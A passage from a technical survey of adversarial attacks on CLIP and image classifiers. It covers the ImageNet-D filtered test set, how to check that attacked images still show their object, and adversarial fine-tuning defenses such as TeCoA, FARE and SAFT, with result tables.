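In the simplest method, the attacker generates many images, runs a classifier on them and keeps the ones the classifier gets wrong. This requires no gradients or clever search. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to build a test set and reports results for several CLIP models.

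ImageNet-D uses 113 everyday objects that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, a set of real photos of objects in unusual positions and places. It pairs each object separately with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, which makes 61,811 pairs. Each pair became a short prompt for Stable Diffusion, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" or "A backpack made of leather". Each prompt therefore varies only the background, the texture or the material.

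Zhang and colleagues then ran four surrogate models on the pictures and kept only the pictures that all four mislabeled. Three of the surrogates were CLIP models: ViT-L/14, a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In tests with one to eight surrogates, each additional surrogate made the remaining pictures harder for models outside the group, but those after the fourth added less difficulty.

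Some of those pictures were failures of the generator, which had not drawn the object in the prompt. Graduate students removed these in a first round. Zhang and colleagues then hired online workers to check the labels, with ten workers for each picture. The workers answered two questions:

- Can you recognize the object, allowing for a rare background, texture, material or style?
- Could the thing in the picture be used as that object?

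A yes to either question was enough. Each task of up to 20 pictures included an obvious example of the object, a picture of something else and two repeated pictures. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The 679 workers who passed agreed with the labels on 91.09% of a sample. This standard is looser than the unanimity required in Brown and colleagues' contest, and the question about use lets in some odd-looking objects, but few attacks in this field have had a human check on this scale.

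The final set has 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 have unusual backgrounds, 498 have unusual textures and 573 have unusual materials. The source of CLIP's errors is often obvious, as when it labeled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket" and a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photos most similar to these pictures, the matches often shared the background or showed an object that belongs in it.

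### What 95% and 22% measure

On the unfiltered pictures, CLIP ViT-L/14 was right 95.8% of the time for backgrounds, 94.0% for textures and 93.8% for materials, compared with 74.6% on real ImageNet photos. Putting an everyday object in a strange place or making it from a strange material therefore seldom fools CLIP when the pictures are unfiltered. CLIP's true error rate may be even lower, because these figures count a picture as CLIP's error when Stable Diffusion drew the wrong thing.

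ViT-L/14's accuracy on the final set is zero because the filter removed every picture it got right. CLIP ViT-B/16 took no part in the filtering, so it gives a fair test, and its accuracy fell from 68.0% on ImageNet to 21.9% on ImageNet-D. Since ImageNet-D contains only pictures that ViT-L/14 got wrong, this result doesn't mean that ViT-B/16 mislabels 78% of all generated pictures. ViT-L/14 erred on only 4% to 6% of the pool, so the pool must have held more than 100,000 pictures, and the 4,835 in the final set are less than 5% of it.

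ViT-B/16's 21.9% accuracy on the final set reflects how far it shares the surrogates' errors. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, the filter would have removed the pictures it gets right and the pictures it gets wrong at the same rate, and its accuracy on the final set would match its accuracy on the whole pool. Zhang and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the whole pool, but it is likely to be high for a CLIP model. The drop to 21.9% means that pictures that fool the four surrogates usually fool ViT-B/16 too.

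Models also share errors on real photos. When Zhang and colleagues applied their filter to ImageNet itself, ViT-B/16 was right on only 11.1% of the photos that remained. Some of those photos may have wrong or debatable official labels, which would lower any model's score, so they aren't necessarily harder than the generated pictures. The advantage of a generator is that it can easily supply unlimited new pictures.

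At these error rates, a random prompt of this kind produces a picture that fools ViT-L/14 about once in 16 to 24 attempts, or somewhat less often if the generator's own mistakes are excluded. Anyone with a copy of CLIP can test the pictures themselves. Shared errors help an attacker because a picture that fools several models has a good chance of fooling another. The attacker has less control over which wrong label the model gives, and the model may misclassify some objects much more often than others.

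### Comparing models on a filtered set

ImageNet-D is less suitable for ranking models, because the choice of surrogates affects the scores. Some of Zhang and colleagues' results were:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 21.6 |
| CLIP RN101 | 62.5 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 72.1 | 12.0 |
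| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 68.7 | 9.3 |

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on the same data in the same way, so they probably share more errors with each other than with other classifiers. A filter that uses three CLIP models should therefore lower the scores of the remaining CLIP models more than the scores of other model families. If another kind of model had beaten CLIP on this set, the filter alone could have been the reason.

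The CLIP models scored higher than the ImageNet classifiers despite this disadvantage. The three CLIP surrogates can't easily explain that lead. Its size is harder to interpret because the fourth surrogate, an ImageNet classifier, would have lowered the scores of similar models. Accuracy on the unfiltered pictures would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report it only for CLIP.

The chatbots' scores look much better than CLIP's, but the two aren't comparable. The chatbots had to choose between only two labels, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated highest, so guessing would give 50%. CLIP had to find the right label in a much longer list. MiniGPT-4, an open chatbot that accepts images, and LLaVA-1.5 both scored 72.0%, and the original LLaVA scored 49.7%. The two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, the newest model in the study, scored 72.9% and 64.8%. That model dates from early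 2024, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy on ImageNet-D through training. Four methods that make ResNet-50 more resistant to noise and blur gave accuracies between 8.8% and 10.1%, no better than the standard model's 10.2%. Training a smaller network, ResNet-18, on generated pictures that the surrogates had labeled correctly raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 27.9%, while the same number of extra ImageNet photos raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet's real photos, however, the network trained with generated pictures was ahead by only 1.3 points, 26.1% to 24.8%. Much of the gain on ImageNet-D may therefore come from adapting to Stable Diffusion's style.

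## How do we know the altered image still shows the original object?

An attack on CLIP succeeds only if CLIP's label is wrong, so someone has to check what the altered image shows. Suppose an attacker edits a photo of a fire engine and CLIP labels the result "tow truck". If the edit has replaced the ladder with a crane, CLIP is right and the attack has failed. Many papers rely on automatic scores for visual similarity, image quality or the match between image and text, which don't reliably identify the object. Human studies are a stronger check, but they have mostly asked whether an image looks real. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) asked people what each image shows, and they nearly always chose the intended object. However, that attack targeted ResNet-50, not CLIP.

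### Correcting a success rate

In a diagram by Chen and colleagues, their attack ACA edits a picture of a Lego fire truck, and the classifier's label changes from "fire engine" to "tow truck". The two vehicles are similar enough that a modest change in shape could make the new label correct.

If a paper reports 100 successes and people find that 20 of the images no longer show the original class, only 80 count. If the attacker tried 125 photos, the success rate falls from 80% to 64%. Because 100 images is a small sample, the true share of invalid successes could be about 8 percentage points higher or lower than 20%.

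Reviewers should check the images counted as successful attacks, because invalid images are more common among them than among all the attacked images. Suppose an attack replaces the object in 100 of 1,000 photos, and the classifier correctly names the new object each time. All 100 count as successes because the prediction no longer matches the original label. If the attack reports 500 successes in total, 20% of them are invalid, although only 10% of the photos lost their object.

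The size of the correction also varies by attack, because stronger attacks tend to do more damage. Jiang and colleagues adapted an earlier attack called NatADiff to a newer image generator and ran it at two strengths. The stronger setting raised its success rate against ResNet-50 from 31.8% to 98.8%, but the share of image pairs in which a segmentation model found the subject in both the attacked and unattacked images fell from 68.2% to 51.0%. The segmentation model may have missed some subjects that were still there, but sorting attacks by raw success rate can still rank highest the one that destroys the most objects.

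### Similarity and quality scores

A limit on LPIPS restricts how different two images look, which is only loosely related to what they show. Repainting the sky and road around a car can produce a large LPIPS distance without changing the car. Turning one breed of dog into another may only require changing the ears and muzzle. A low distance makes it more likely that the image still shows the original object, particularly if the wrong label is for something very different, but it doesn't prove it.

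Image-quality scores are even less informative about the class. They come from networks that predict how good a picture looks, without any information about what it should contain, so an attractive picture of the wrong object would also score well. On one score, NIMA-AVA, Chen and colleagues report 5.15 for the clean photos and 5.54 for ACA's altered versions. The altered versions also scored better than the clean photos on the other four measures they used. Redrawing the photos with no attack left NIMA-AVA at 5.15, so the attack caused the increase. Chen and colleagues suggest that the scoring networks were trained on collections that include retouched photos, and that ACA's edits resemble retouching. They also show examples in which the edit changed the main subject.

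Fazlija and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgment. They ran six attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes, then recruited participants online. Participants had to pass a color-vision test and a comprehension test. The 346 people in the final sample each rated 50 real photos and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). They also saw six images that checked whether they were paying attention. The automatic score below combines the attacks' rankings on eight measures and can range from 0 to 40. AdvPP is a diffusion attack from 2024.

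| Attack | People's rating, altered photos | People's rating, real photos | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 17 |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 0.92 | 21 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 21 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 1.03 | 31 |

Natural Color Fool had the best automatic score by a wide margin, but people found its images the most obviously modified. ACA had the worst automatic score, although its images were among the harder to spot. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare each altered photo with its original. Even the measure that agreed best with people's judgments rarely had a correlation with them above 0.3.

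### CLIP as the judge

CLIP can score how well a picture matches the name of its intended class. Zhu and colleagues used this score as a check in their prompt search, which is reasonable when the target is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, as it was in their experiments. If the target were CLIP, the check would be circular. The attack is designed to lower CLIP's score for the true class, so a picture that clearly shows a cat but fools CLIP may fail the check.

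The check can also pass pictures it should reject. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) wanted to create pictures from text by searching an image generator's inputs for the result with the highest CLIP similarity to the text. In one test, they started from a picture of a dog and searched for "A photo of a cat". The similarity rose, but the picture still showed the dog, with slightly different colors. In another test, they raised a photo's similarity to a text with pixel changes too small to notice.

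Their remedy, AugCLIP, averages the score over randomly altered copies of the picture:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(t,x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t))\big].$$

Here π recolors, shifts, resizes or partly blanks out the image to produce copies x'. A tiny pattern that works on the original will usually fail on many of the copies, so the search has to make a change that also works on them. With this score, the search turned the dog into a white cat. AugCLIP is therefore harder to fool by accident, but it still relies on CLIP. If CLIP mistakes a plunger on a badminton court for a tennis racket, it will probably make the same mistake on most of the copies.

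An attacker can use the same averaging, which makes the labels less certain. NatADiff, which Collins, French and colleagues (2025) originally built on Stable Diffusion, averages the classifier's outputs over transformed copies of the picture before computing the gradient. This weakens invisible patterns and encourages visible features of the wrong class. The attack also mixes a prompt that names both classes into the guidance, because real photos that fool classifiers often contain features of the wrong class. The resulting pictures fool more classifiers but are more likely to really show the wrong class. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible artifacts inflated the success rate of the version that targeted random classes on a large vision transformer. That version had the highest average success rate in their main comparison, 73.2%, and the worst image quality.

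A different model could judge the images, if it doesn't share CLIP's errors. Fazlija and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cost about a sixth of a cent per image, while a full human study cost about £215. GPT-4o recognized 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. The researchers recommend it only as a rough first check. Newer models may do better, but the researchers tested whether GPT-4o could tell that an image was modified, so their results don't show how well a model would identify the object.

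### Asking people whether it looks real

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* includes a user study of the recoloring attack cAdv and the texture attack tAdv. Bhattad and colleagues showed each of 200 altered images per attack beside its original for three seconds, and online workers then picked the more realistic one. At least ten workers judged each pair, and 598 took part in all. If workers couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the altered image half the time, for a score of 0.5. The main reported scores were 0.476 for cAdv and 0.433 for tAdv. A conventional pixel attack, with its limit on pixel changes raised to about a third of the full range, scored 0.332.

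Fazlija and colleagues' participants detected cAdv's changes much more easily, rating its images close to "definitely modified". They had unlimited time and spent nearly seven seconds per image on average. The attack in their study also had to fool a more robust classifier, which probably required larger color changes. Whether people notice an attack therefore depends on how long they look and which model it targets.

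Neither study asked people to name the object, and realism is a poor guide to whether an image still shows the original one. In an early version of cAdv with no limits on color, a gray road turned blue and the classifier labeled the car on it "tench", a kind of fish. The picture looks wrong, but anyone can see the car. An attack that turned every fire engine into a perfectly realistic tow truck, on the other hand, would score 0.5 in Bhattad and colleagues' test. Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires that people still give the image its original label, but their study measured only how modified the images looked. They describe ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract way. This is a reason to doubt some of ACA's successes, but we can't tell from it how many are invalid.

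### Asking people what it shows

Jiang and colleagues start with a subject, such as a particular dog or teapot, and add a second object, which they call a carrier, to the background. This gives the attack somewhere besides the subject to make its changes. At a strength that fooled ResNet-50 every time, the subject's similarity to its unattacked version, measured with the vision network DINOv3, was 0.79 without a carrier and up to 0.98 with one. Three people then identified the main subject of each of 5,400 attacked pictures, choosing from four labels: the real subject, the attack's target class and two unrelated ones. The majority chose the real subject for all but two pictures.

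This is strong evidence that the subject survived, but it doesn't establish that the classifier was wrong. In a third of the pictures, the carrier was meant to be an object of the target class. If the attacker wants the label "school bus" and puts a school bus behind the dog, both labels fit. These pictures also transferred best. For one version of the attack, other classifiers ranked the target among their five most likely labels 52.1% of the time when the carrier belonged to the target class, and 3.0% of the time when it didn't. Jiang and colleagues call this a trade-off between transferability and separation from the target. Under a definition that requires a single correct label, many of the transfers would not count.

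Altering an image can also change people's answers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes experiments with handwritten digits that are ambiguous to artificial neural networks. Older methods produced images that people couldn't recognize, so their answers were close to random. Images made with a diffusion model, which kept the digits natural, could influence what people saw. An attack that moves an image toward a classifier's decision boundary may therefore also move it toward a boundary in human perception. A majority vote hides how divided the voters were. Brown and colleagues' contest avoided this by requiring every judge to agree.

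All of these studies used images built to fool ordinary classifiers. ImageNet-D's human check is the most relevant to CLIP of those described so far, because three of the four models used to select its images were CLIP models.

### More than one right label

Even an unaltered photo may have several correct labels. Fazlija and colleagues took their test images from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, after removing those that contained no ImageNet object or more than one. Only 39,394 remained, so more than a fifth of the photos had no single correct label. The removed photos include ones of a starfish with a sea anemone, a skier on an alp, and a teddy bear in a cradle. If an attack changes the label of the last photo from "cradle" to "teddy bear", it has not caused an error. ImageNet also has separate classes with nearly identical names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

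The user chooses the names CLIP picks from, so the same image can fool CLIP with one list and not with another. Suppose a picture of a great white shark has a cosine of 0.28 with its own name, 0.29 with "tiger shark" and 0.15 with "fire engine". CLIP labels it "tiger shark", but if the user deletes that name, CLIP labels it correctly. Deleting wrong names only removes competitors, so it can undo a successful attack but never create one. For the same reason, the pictures that fooled CLIP in Hu and colleagues' test with four vehicle names would still not get their original label if the user added more names. But one of the added names might also fit the picture, such as "cab" for a taxi, and then the new label could be correct.

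Attacks can exploit similar class names. When NatADiff is given no target, it uses CLIP's text encoder to choose the class whose name is most similar to the true one. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the average success rate across nine classifiers from 56.8% with random targets to 68.2%. So the easiest errors to cause are often the least serious and the ones people are most likely to disagree about.

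Hu and colleagues designed InSUR's harder task, with its broad labels, to exclude such errors. They choose the broad category for each label from WordNet's hierarchy, in which a great white shark is a kind of shark and a shark is a kind of fish, as follows:

1. Link every ImageNet label to all the broader terms above it.
2. Remove by hand the terms that are too general.
3. On each path up from a label, select the lowest broad term that is left.
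4. If one selected term falls under another, keep only the broader one.

The prompt then names both levels, as in "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". With B(y) for the broad category of the true label and A(k) for the set of all terms above a label k, the attack succeeds only if

$$B(y)\notin A(f(x')).$$

Across four surrogates, InSUR's success rate ranged from 62.0% to 75.8% with the ordinary labels and from 47.9% to 57.4% with the broad ones. Hu and colleagues generated new pictures for the harder, broad-label task, so the difference isn't an exact count of the successes in which the model only chose a near-synonym.

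The evaluation compares each altered picture with its unattacked twin rather than using CLIP or a similar network to judge whether it shows the right object, since an attack could fool that network too. Only pictures whose twin is labeled correctly count. If 80 of 100 twins get the right label and the attack works on 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50%. The twin shows that the generator could draw the object, and a small LPIPS distance between the two pictures suggests that the attack didn't replace it. Neither proves that the altered picture still shows the object, because the comparison depends on visual similarity and no person looks at the result.

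The taxonomy also can't help when a picture contains two objects of different kinds. A cradle and a teddy bear belong to different categories, so a classifier that outputs "teddy bear" for a picture of both would still count as fooled. To catch such cases, someone has to list every object in the picture that matches one of the classifier's labels.

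## Does CLIP fine-tuned against small pixel changes resist larger natural ones?

Fine-tuning CLIP against small pixel changes probably gives it little resistance to larger natural ones, although nobody appears to have run the most direct test. In adversarial fine-tuning, the best-known defense for CLIP, researchers attack training images with small pixel changes and adjust CLIP's image encoder to resist them. The result, usually called robust CLIP, labels up to 62% of ImageNet photos correctly under attacks that make ordinary CLIP mislabel all of them. But a 2026 audit found that robust CLIP usually did worse than ordinary CLIP on difficult real photos, misleading written labels and odd generated animals. Much of that deficit may come from a general loss of accuracy that fine-tuning causes. The closest evidence on edits made with a diffusion model comes from ImageNet classifiers, which the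 same kind of training did not protect.

### How TeCoA and FARE change the encoder

The two main methods fine-tune only CLIP's image encoder. Both repeatedly search for the pixel change within the budget that does the most damage to a training image, and then adjust the encoder's weights to reduce that damage. They differ in how they measure damage.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures it with ImageNet's class names. With $x_i$ for a training photo and $y_i$ for its class, it solves

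$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{ce}(\phi, z, y_i),$$

where $L_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy over the 1,000 class prompts. The attacked photo z of a dog should still match "A photo of a dog" better than it matches any other prompt.

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels and no text. It compares the attacked image with what the original encoder $\phi_{org}$ produced for the clean one:

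$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{org}(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

If the image vector stays in place, so do its cosines with every possible prompt, including prompts for classes that never appeared in training. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a version of this for clean images. For any text t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{org}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{org}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\ \|\phi_{org}(x)\|_2\big)}.$$

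The guarantee's condition is hard to meet because CLIP's labels often depend on tiny differences in cosine similarity. If the right prompt's cosine is 0.02 higher than the runner-up's, the label can't change as long as both cosines move by less than 0.01. The guarantee only applies here if the distance between the old and new image vectors is less than 0.5% of the old vector's length.

In FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues train the encoder to reproduce the original CLIP encoder's vectors, and therefore its mistakes. A FARE encoder that matched the original perfectly would still label ImageNet-D's image of a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks", and would keep that label when someone changed the pixels slightly. On a fixed set of natural images, FARE should therefore at best roughly match the accuracy of ordinary CLIP. TeCoA trains on true labels, so it could in principle correct such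 errors, but only for the kinds of scenes that ImageNet contains.

### What the training gains within its budget

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 with both methods and two budgets, 2/255 and 4/255. They used two passes through ImageNet, at about 0.2% of the computing cost of training CLIP in the first place. They then ran two strong gradient attacks of 100 steps each, with full access to the encoder, on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The accuracies, in percent, were:

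| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, no attack | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
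| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The gains are large, but so are the losses in clean accuracy. TeCoA did best on ImageNet, whose labels it had trained on, but lost 13 to 19 points of clean accuracy on other datasets, while FARE lost 6 to 12. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the same division of strengths. Its TeCoA-based encoder reached 49.4% on ImageNet at 4/255, and its FARE-based encoder reached 33.3% on the other datasets, so two years of work have raised these figures only modestly.

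Robustness also declines quickly as the attack grows. When the attack budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 lost almost two thirds of its remaining ImageNet accuracy. A person can still barely see a change of 4/255, and repainting a car changes pixels by far more than that.

### "Semantic" fine-tuning still limits the pixels

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT. The "semantic" in its name refers to richer text, although SAFT is the clearest case among newer methods whose names suggest a defense against semantic attacks. The attacker in SAFT's training may change each pixel value by no more than 1/255, a tighter limit than TeCoA and FARE usually have.

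The method is motivated by a weakness in the attacks that earlier methods train on. Such an attack may lower an image's similarity to "A photo of a platypus" without changing its similarity to a fuller description, such as one that mentions a duck's bill. Zhang and colleagues attacked images from six animal classes in the usual way. Every attacked image scored lower against the short template, but only 64.8% scored lower against descriptions from a language model, and only 28.6% did on a measure that also compares those descriptions with separate parts of the image.

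SAFT therefore has a language model write several descriptions of each class. It ranks them by their similarity to the class name, to weed out false ones, and keeps the top five. With $t_y^{(1)}$ to $t_y^{(5)}$ for the descriptions of class y, the training attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 1/255}\ \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_y^{(k)})\big),$$

and the fine-tuning raises the same average again.

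Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested it on 15 other datasets. Under a 1/255 attack, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method, 26.0% for TeCoA and 17.9% for FARE. Under a 4/255 attack, SAFT fell to 8.7% and TeCoA to 2.3%.

The richer text may not be the cause of the improvement. In a test on four datasets, average robust accuracy was 50.3% with one description per class, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. Half of the ten settings did worse than the earlier method that SAFT builds on, which averaged 47.1% on the same datasets. If richer text were the main cause, the results would probably follow a steadier pattern. Whatever the cause, the training does not expose the encoder to changes in color, season or camera angle.

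### Robust CLIP on pictures that nobody optimized against it

The broadest comparison on natural images comes from Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. They audited 22 models: three of OpenAI's CLIP models, another CLIP model with a ResNet encoder, six robust CLIP encoders (four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA) and 12 models from the newer SigLIP2, PaLiGemma2 and BLIP2 families. They tested three kinds of difficult picture:

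- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photos in 200 ImageNet classes. Its makers kept only photos for which ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability below 15%. People label about 90% of them correctly.
- The typographic images show one thing and name another. RTA-100 has 1,000 photos of objects with a misleading printed or handwritten label attached, and a second set adds wrong class names digitally to ImageNet photos.
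- The animal pictures come from the prompt search of Zhu and colleagues, which Jia and colleagues ran with an open image generator, Z-Image. They used 100 pictures for each of ten animals.

Robust CLIP correctly labeled 34.2% of ImageNet-A and 31.6% of RTA-100, less than standard CLIP on both. Even standard CLIP labeled only 38.3% of the animal pictures correctly, with ten animals to choose from. SigLIP2 did best overall.

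The audit also covered two other tasks, outlining objects in a picture and answering questions about the picture. For these, Jia and colleagues kept the image encoders fixed and attached components to them. They conclude that robust CLIP does worse than standard CLIP in most cases across the three tasks, and that robust training "can amplify natural adversarial vulnerabilities".

They also mapped which parts of a picture influenced the answer. On typographic images, standard CLIP's maps centered on the written word. Robust CLIP's maps were smoother and less concentrated but still highlighted the text. This would be expected from FARE in particular, because it copies the original encoder's vectors, and that encoder responds strongly to writing.

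### A special weakness or a general loss?

"Amplify" implies that robust CLIP has a particular problem with natural variation. Jia and colleagues support this by describing its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos as comparable to standard CLIP's. If the two models were equally accurate on ordinary photos and robust CLIP were much less accurate on hard ones, the training would have specifically harmed its ability to handle natural variation.

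The size of the ImageNet-A gap is uncertain because Jia and colleagues show standard CLIP's score only in a chart. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 47.8% on ImageNet-A and 66.7% on ImageNet. That would put robust CLIP about 14 points behind on ImageNet-A. Schlarmann and colleagues' robust encoders use the larger ViT-L/14, so the gap could be wider between encoders of equal size.

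ImageNet is a poor baseline for this comparison, however, because researchers usually train robust CLIP on it. That training offsets the accuracy loss that fine-tuning would otherwise cause on ImageNet, as it does on other datasets. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet instead reduced clean accuracy on full ImageNet from 59.7% to 40.5–48.8% with FARE and to 27.8–34.9% with TeCoA.

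A fairer baseline is accuracy on other unattacked images. Averaging Schlarmann and colleagues' four robust encoders gives these figures:

| Unattacked images | Original CLIP (%) | Average of four robust encoders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.6 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 87.9 | 80.0 |
| All 13 datasets other than ImageNet | 73.1 | 60.6 |
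| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.9 | 55.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 23.1 |

Robust CLIP loses an average of 12.5 points on datasets not designed to be difficult. The loss of about 14 points on ImageNet-A is similar, and much smaller than the loss on satellite images. By this measure, most of the audit's result could be the usual loss from fine-tuning.

Jia and colleagues' interpretation still has some support. Accuracy seems to fall more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, even though all three use ImageNet's class names. But a slightly weaker encoder will lose more correct labels on hard photos, where the right class leads by a small margin, than on easy ones. ImageNet-A consists of photos chosen for their difficulty, so a larger drop there doesn't require a special weakness.

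The audit also pools four FARE encoders with two TeCoA encoders, which is a problem because the two methods reduce clean accuracy by very different amounts. On ImageNet-R, the mildest FARE encoder lost 2.4 points and the strictest TeCoA encoder lost 13.6. If a general loss of accuracy explains the audit's results, the FARE encoders should score close to standard CLIP on ImageNet-A and the TeCoA encoders well below it. Separate scores for the two methods would test this.

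The audit also used the same images for every model. Nobody searched for photos, labels or scenes that would fool robust CLIP specifically, so the audit measures accuracy on difficult images and is weak evidence of how well either model would withstand an attacker. A separate search against each model could even reverse their ranking. Standard CLIP's accuracy might fall to zero while robust CLIP still classified some images correctly, as happens with small pixel changes.

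*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the general loss. TeCoA pulls every photo of a dog toward the same short sentence, whereas CLIP's original training matched each image with its own caption, so TeCoA does not train the encoder to preserve the differences between dog photos. The paper's method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image–text pairs from the web. It chooses pixel changes for a whole batch of images together so that the images match each other's captions, then trains the encoder to restore the right pairs. Xing and colleagues report better results than earlier fine-tuning methods on 14 datasets. If the general loss is what hurts robust CLIP on natural images, this kind of training should help there too, even though its attack still makes only small pixel changes.

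### Patches and concentrated changes

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested robust CLIP against changes outside the limits used in its training, although the changes don't look natural. Their attack makes one fixed pattern that fools CLIP when added to almost any image. They optimize the pattern on a pool of up to 64 CLIP-style encoders, none of them TeCoA or FARE, then test it on models outside the pool.

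The pattern has three versions. The first may change every color value by up to 12/255. The second has an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This lets an attacker trade many small changes for fewer large ones. For example, shifting all 150,528 values of an image by 2 levels uses the same L2 budget as shifting 2,352 of them by 16 levels. The third is a patch, which may completely change the pixels in a small area.

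Huang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of the original accuracy that the model loses, so errors from before the attack don't count. The averages over eight datasets were:

| Pattern | Nine ordinary CLIP-style encoders (%) | FARE (%) | TeCoA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12/255 on every value | 75.6 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| L2 budget | 89.7 | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| Patch | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

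The figures for ordinary encoders are for the attack with the full pool of 64. The robust encoders were trained with a budget of 2/255 but held up well against a pattern six times as strong, partly because the pattern came from other models. When attackers had full access to the same kind of FARE encoder, 4/255 removed most of its accuracy.

Huang and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP remains vulnerable to both patches and L2 changes, and suggest that the cause is training against only one kind of attack. The table clearly shows the vulnerability to patches. Fine-tuning made no difference, and on ImageNet the patch removed 99.9% of the accuracy of both robust encoders. Their conclusion is too broad for L2 changes, where TeCoA lost only 27.0% of its accuracy on average and 13.9% on ImageNet, far less than ordinary encoders lost. FARE's loss was between TeCoA's and that of ordinary encoders.

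An attacker with access to a robust encoder could presumably do better than these transferred patterns, so the rates for robust CLIP are probably underestimates. The patch result is more worrying for physical attacks, because someone can print a patch and stick it on an object. It is weaker evidence about recoloring or relighting, which change how a whole scene looks without adding a pattern.

### The precedent from ImageNet classifiers

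The best evidence on natural-looking edits is older and comes from ImageNet classifiers rather than CLIP. When Liu and colleagues introduced Instruct2Attack, the attack that follows a written instruction such as "make it in snow", they also tested it on ten ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained against small pixel changes. One of them, a version of Swin-L, then led RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

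For comparison, they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel attacks, with a budget of 4/255, along with several attacks that make larger changes. The fog and snow attacks lay an optimized layer of mist or flakes over the photo. The warping attack is stAdv, which bends outlines, and the color attack, PerC-AL, looks for changes that are large in pixel terms but hard to see. The accuracies, in percent, were:

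| Attack | Swin-L, ordinary | Swin-L, robust | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 64.0 |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Fog layer | 6.9 | 60.8 | 6.8 | 36.2 |
| Snow layer | 8.7 | 62.3 | 1.1 | 40.4 |
| Warping | 3.0 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 36.6 |
| Color | 57.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 18.7 |
| Instruct2Attack | 8.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

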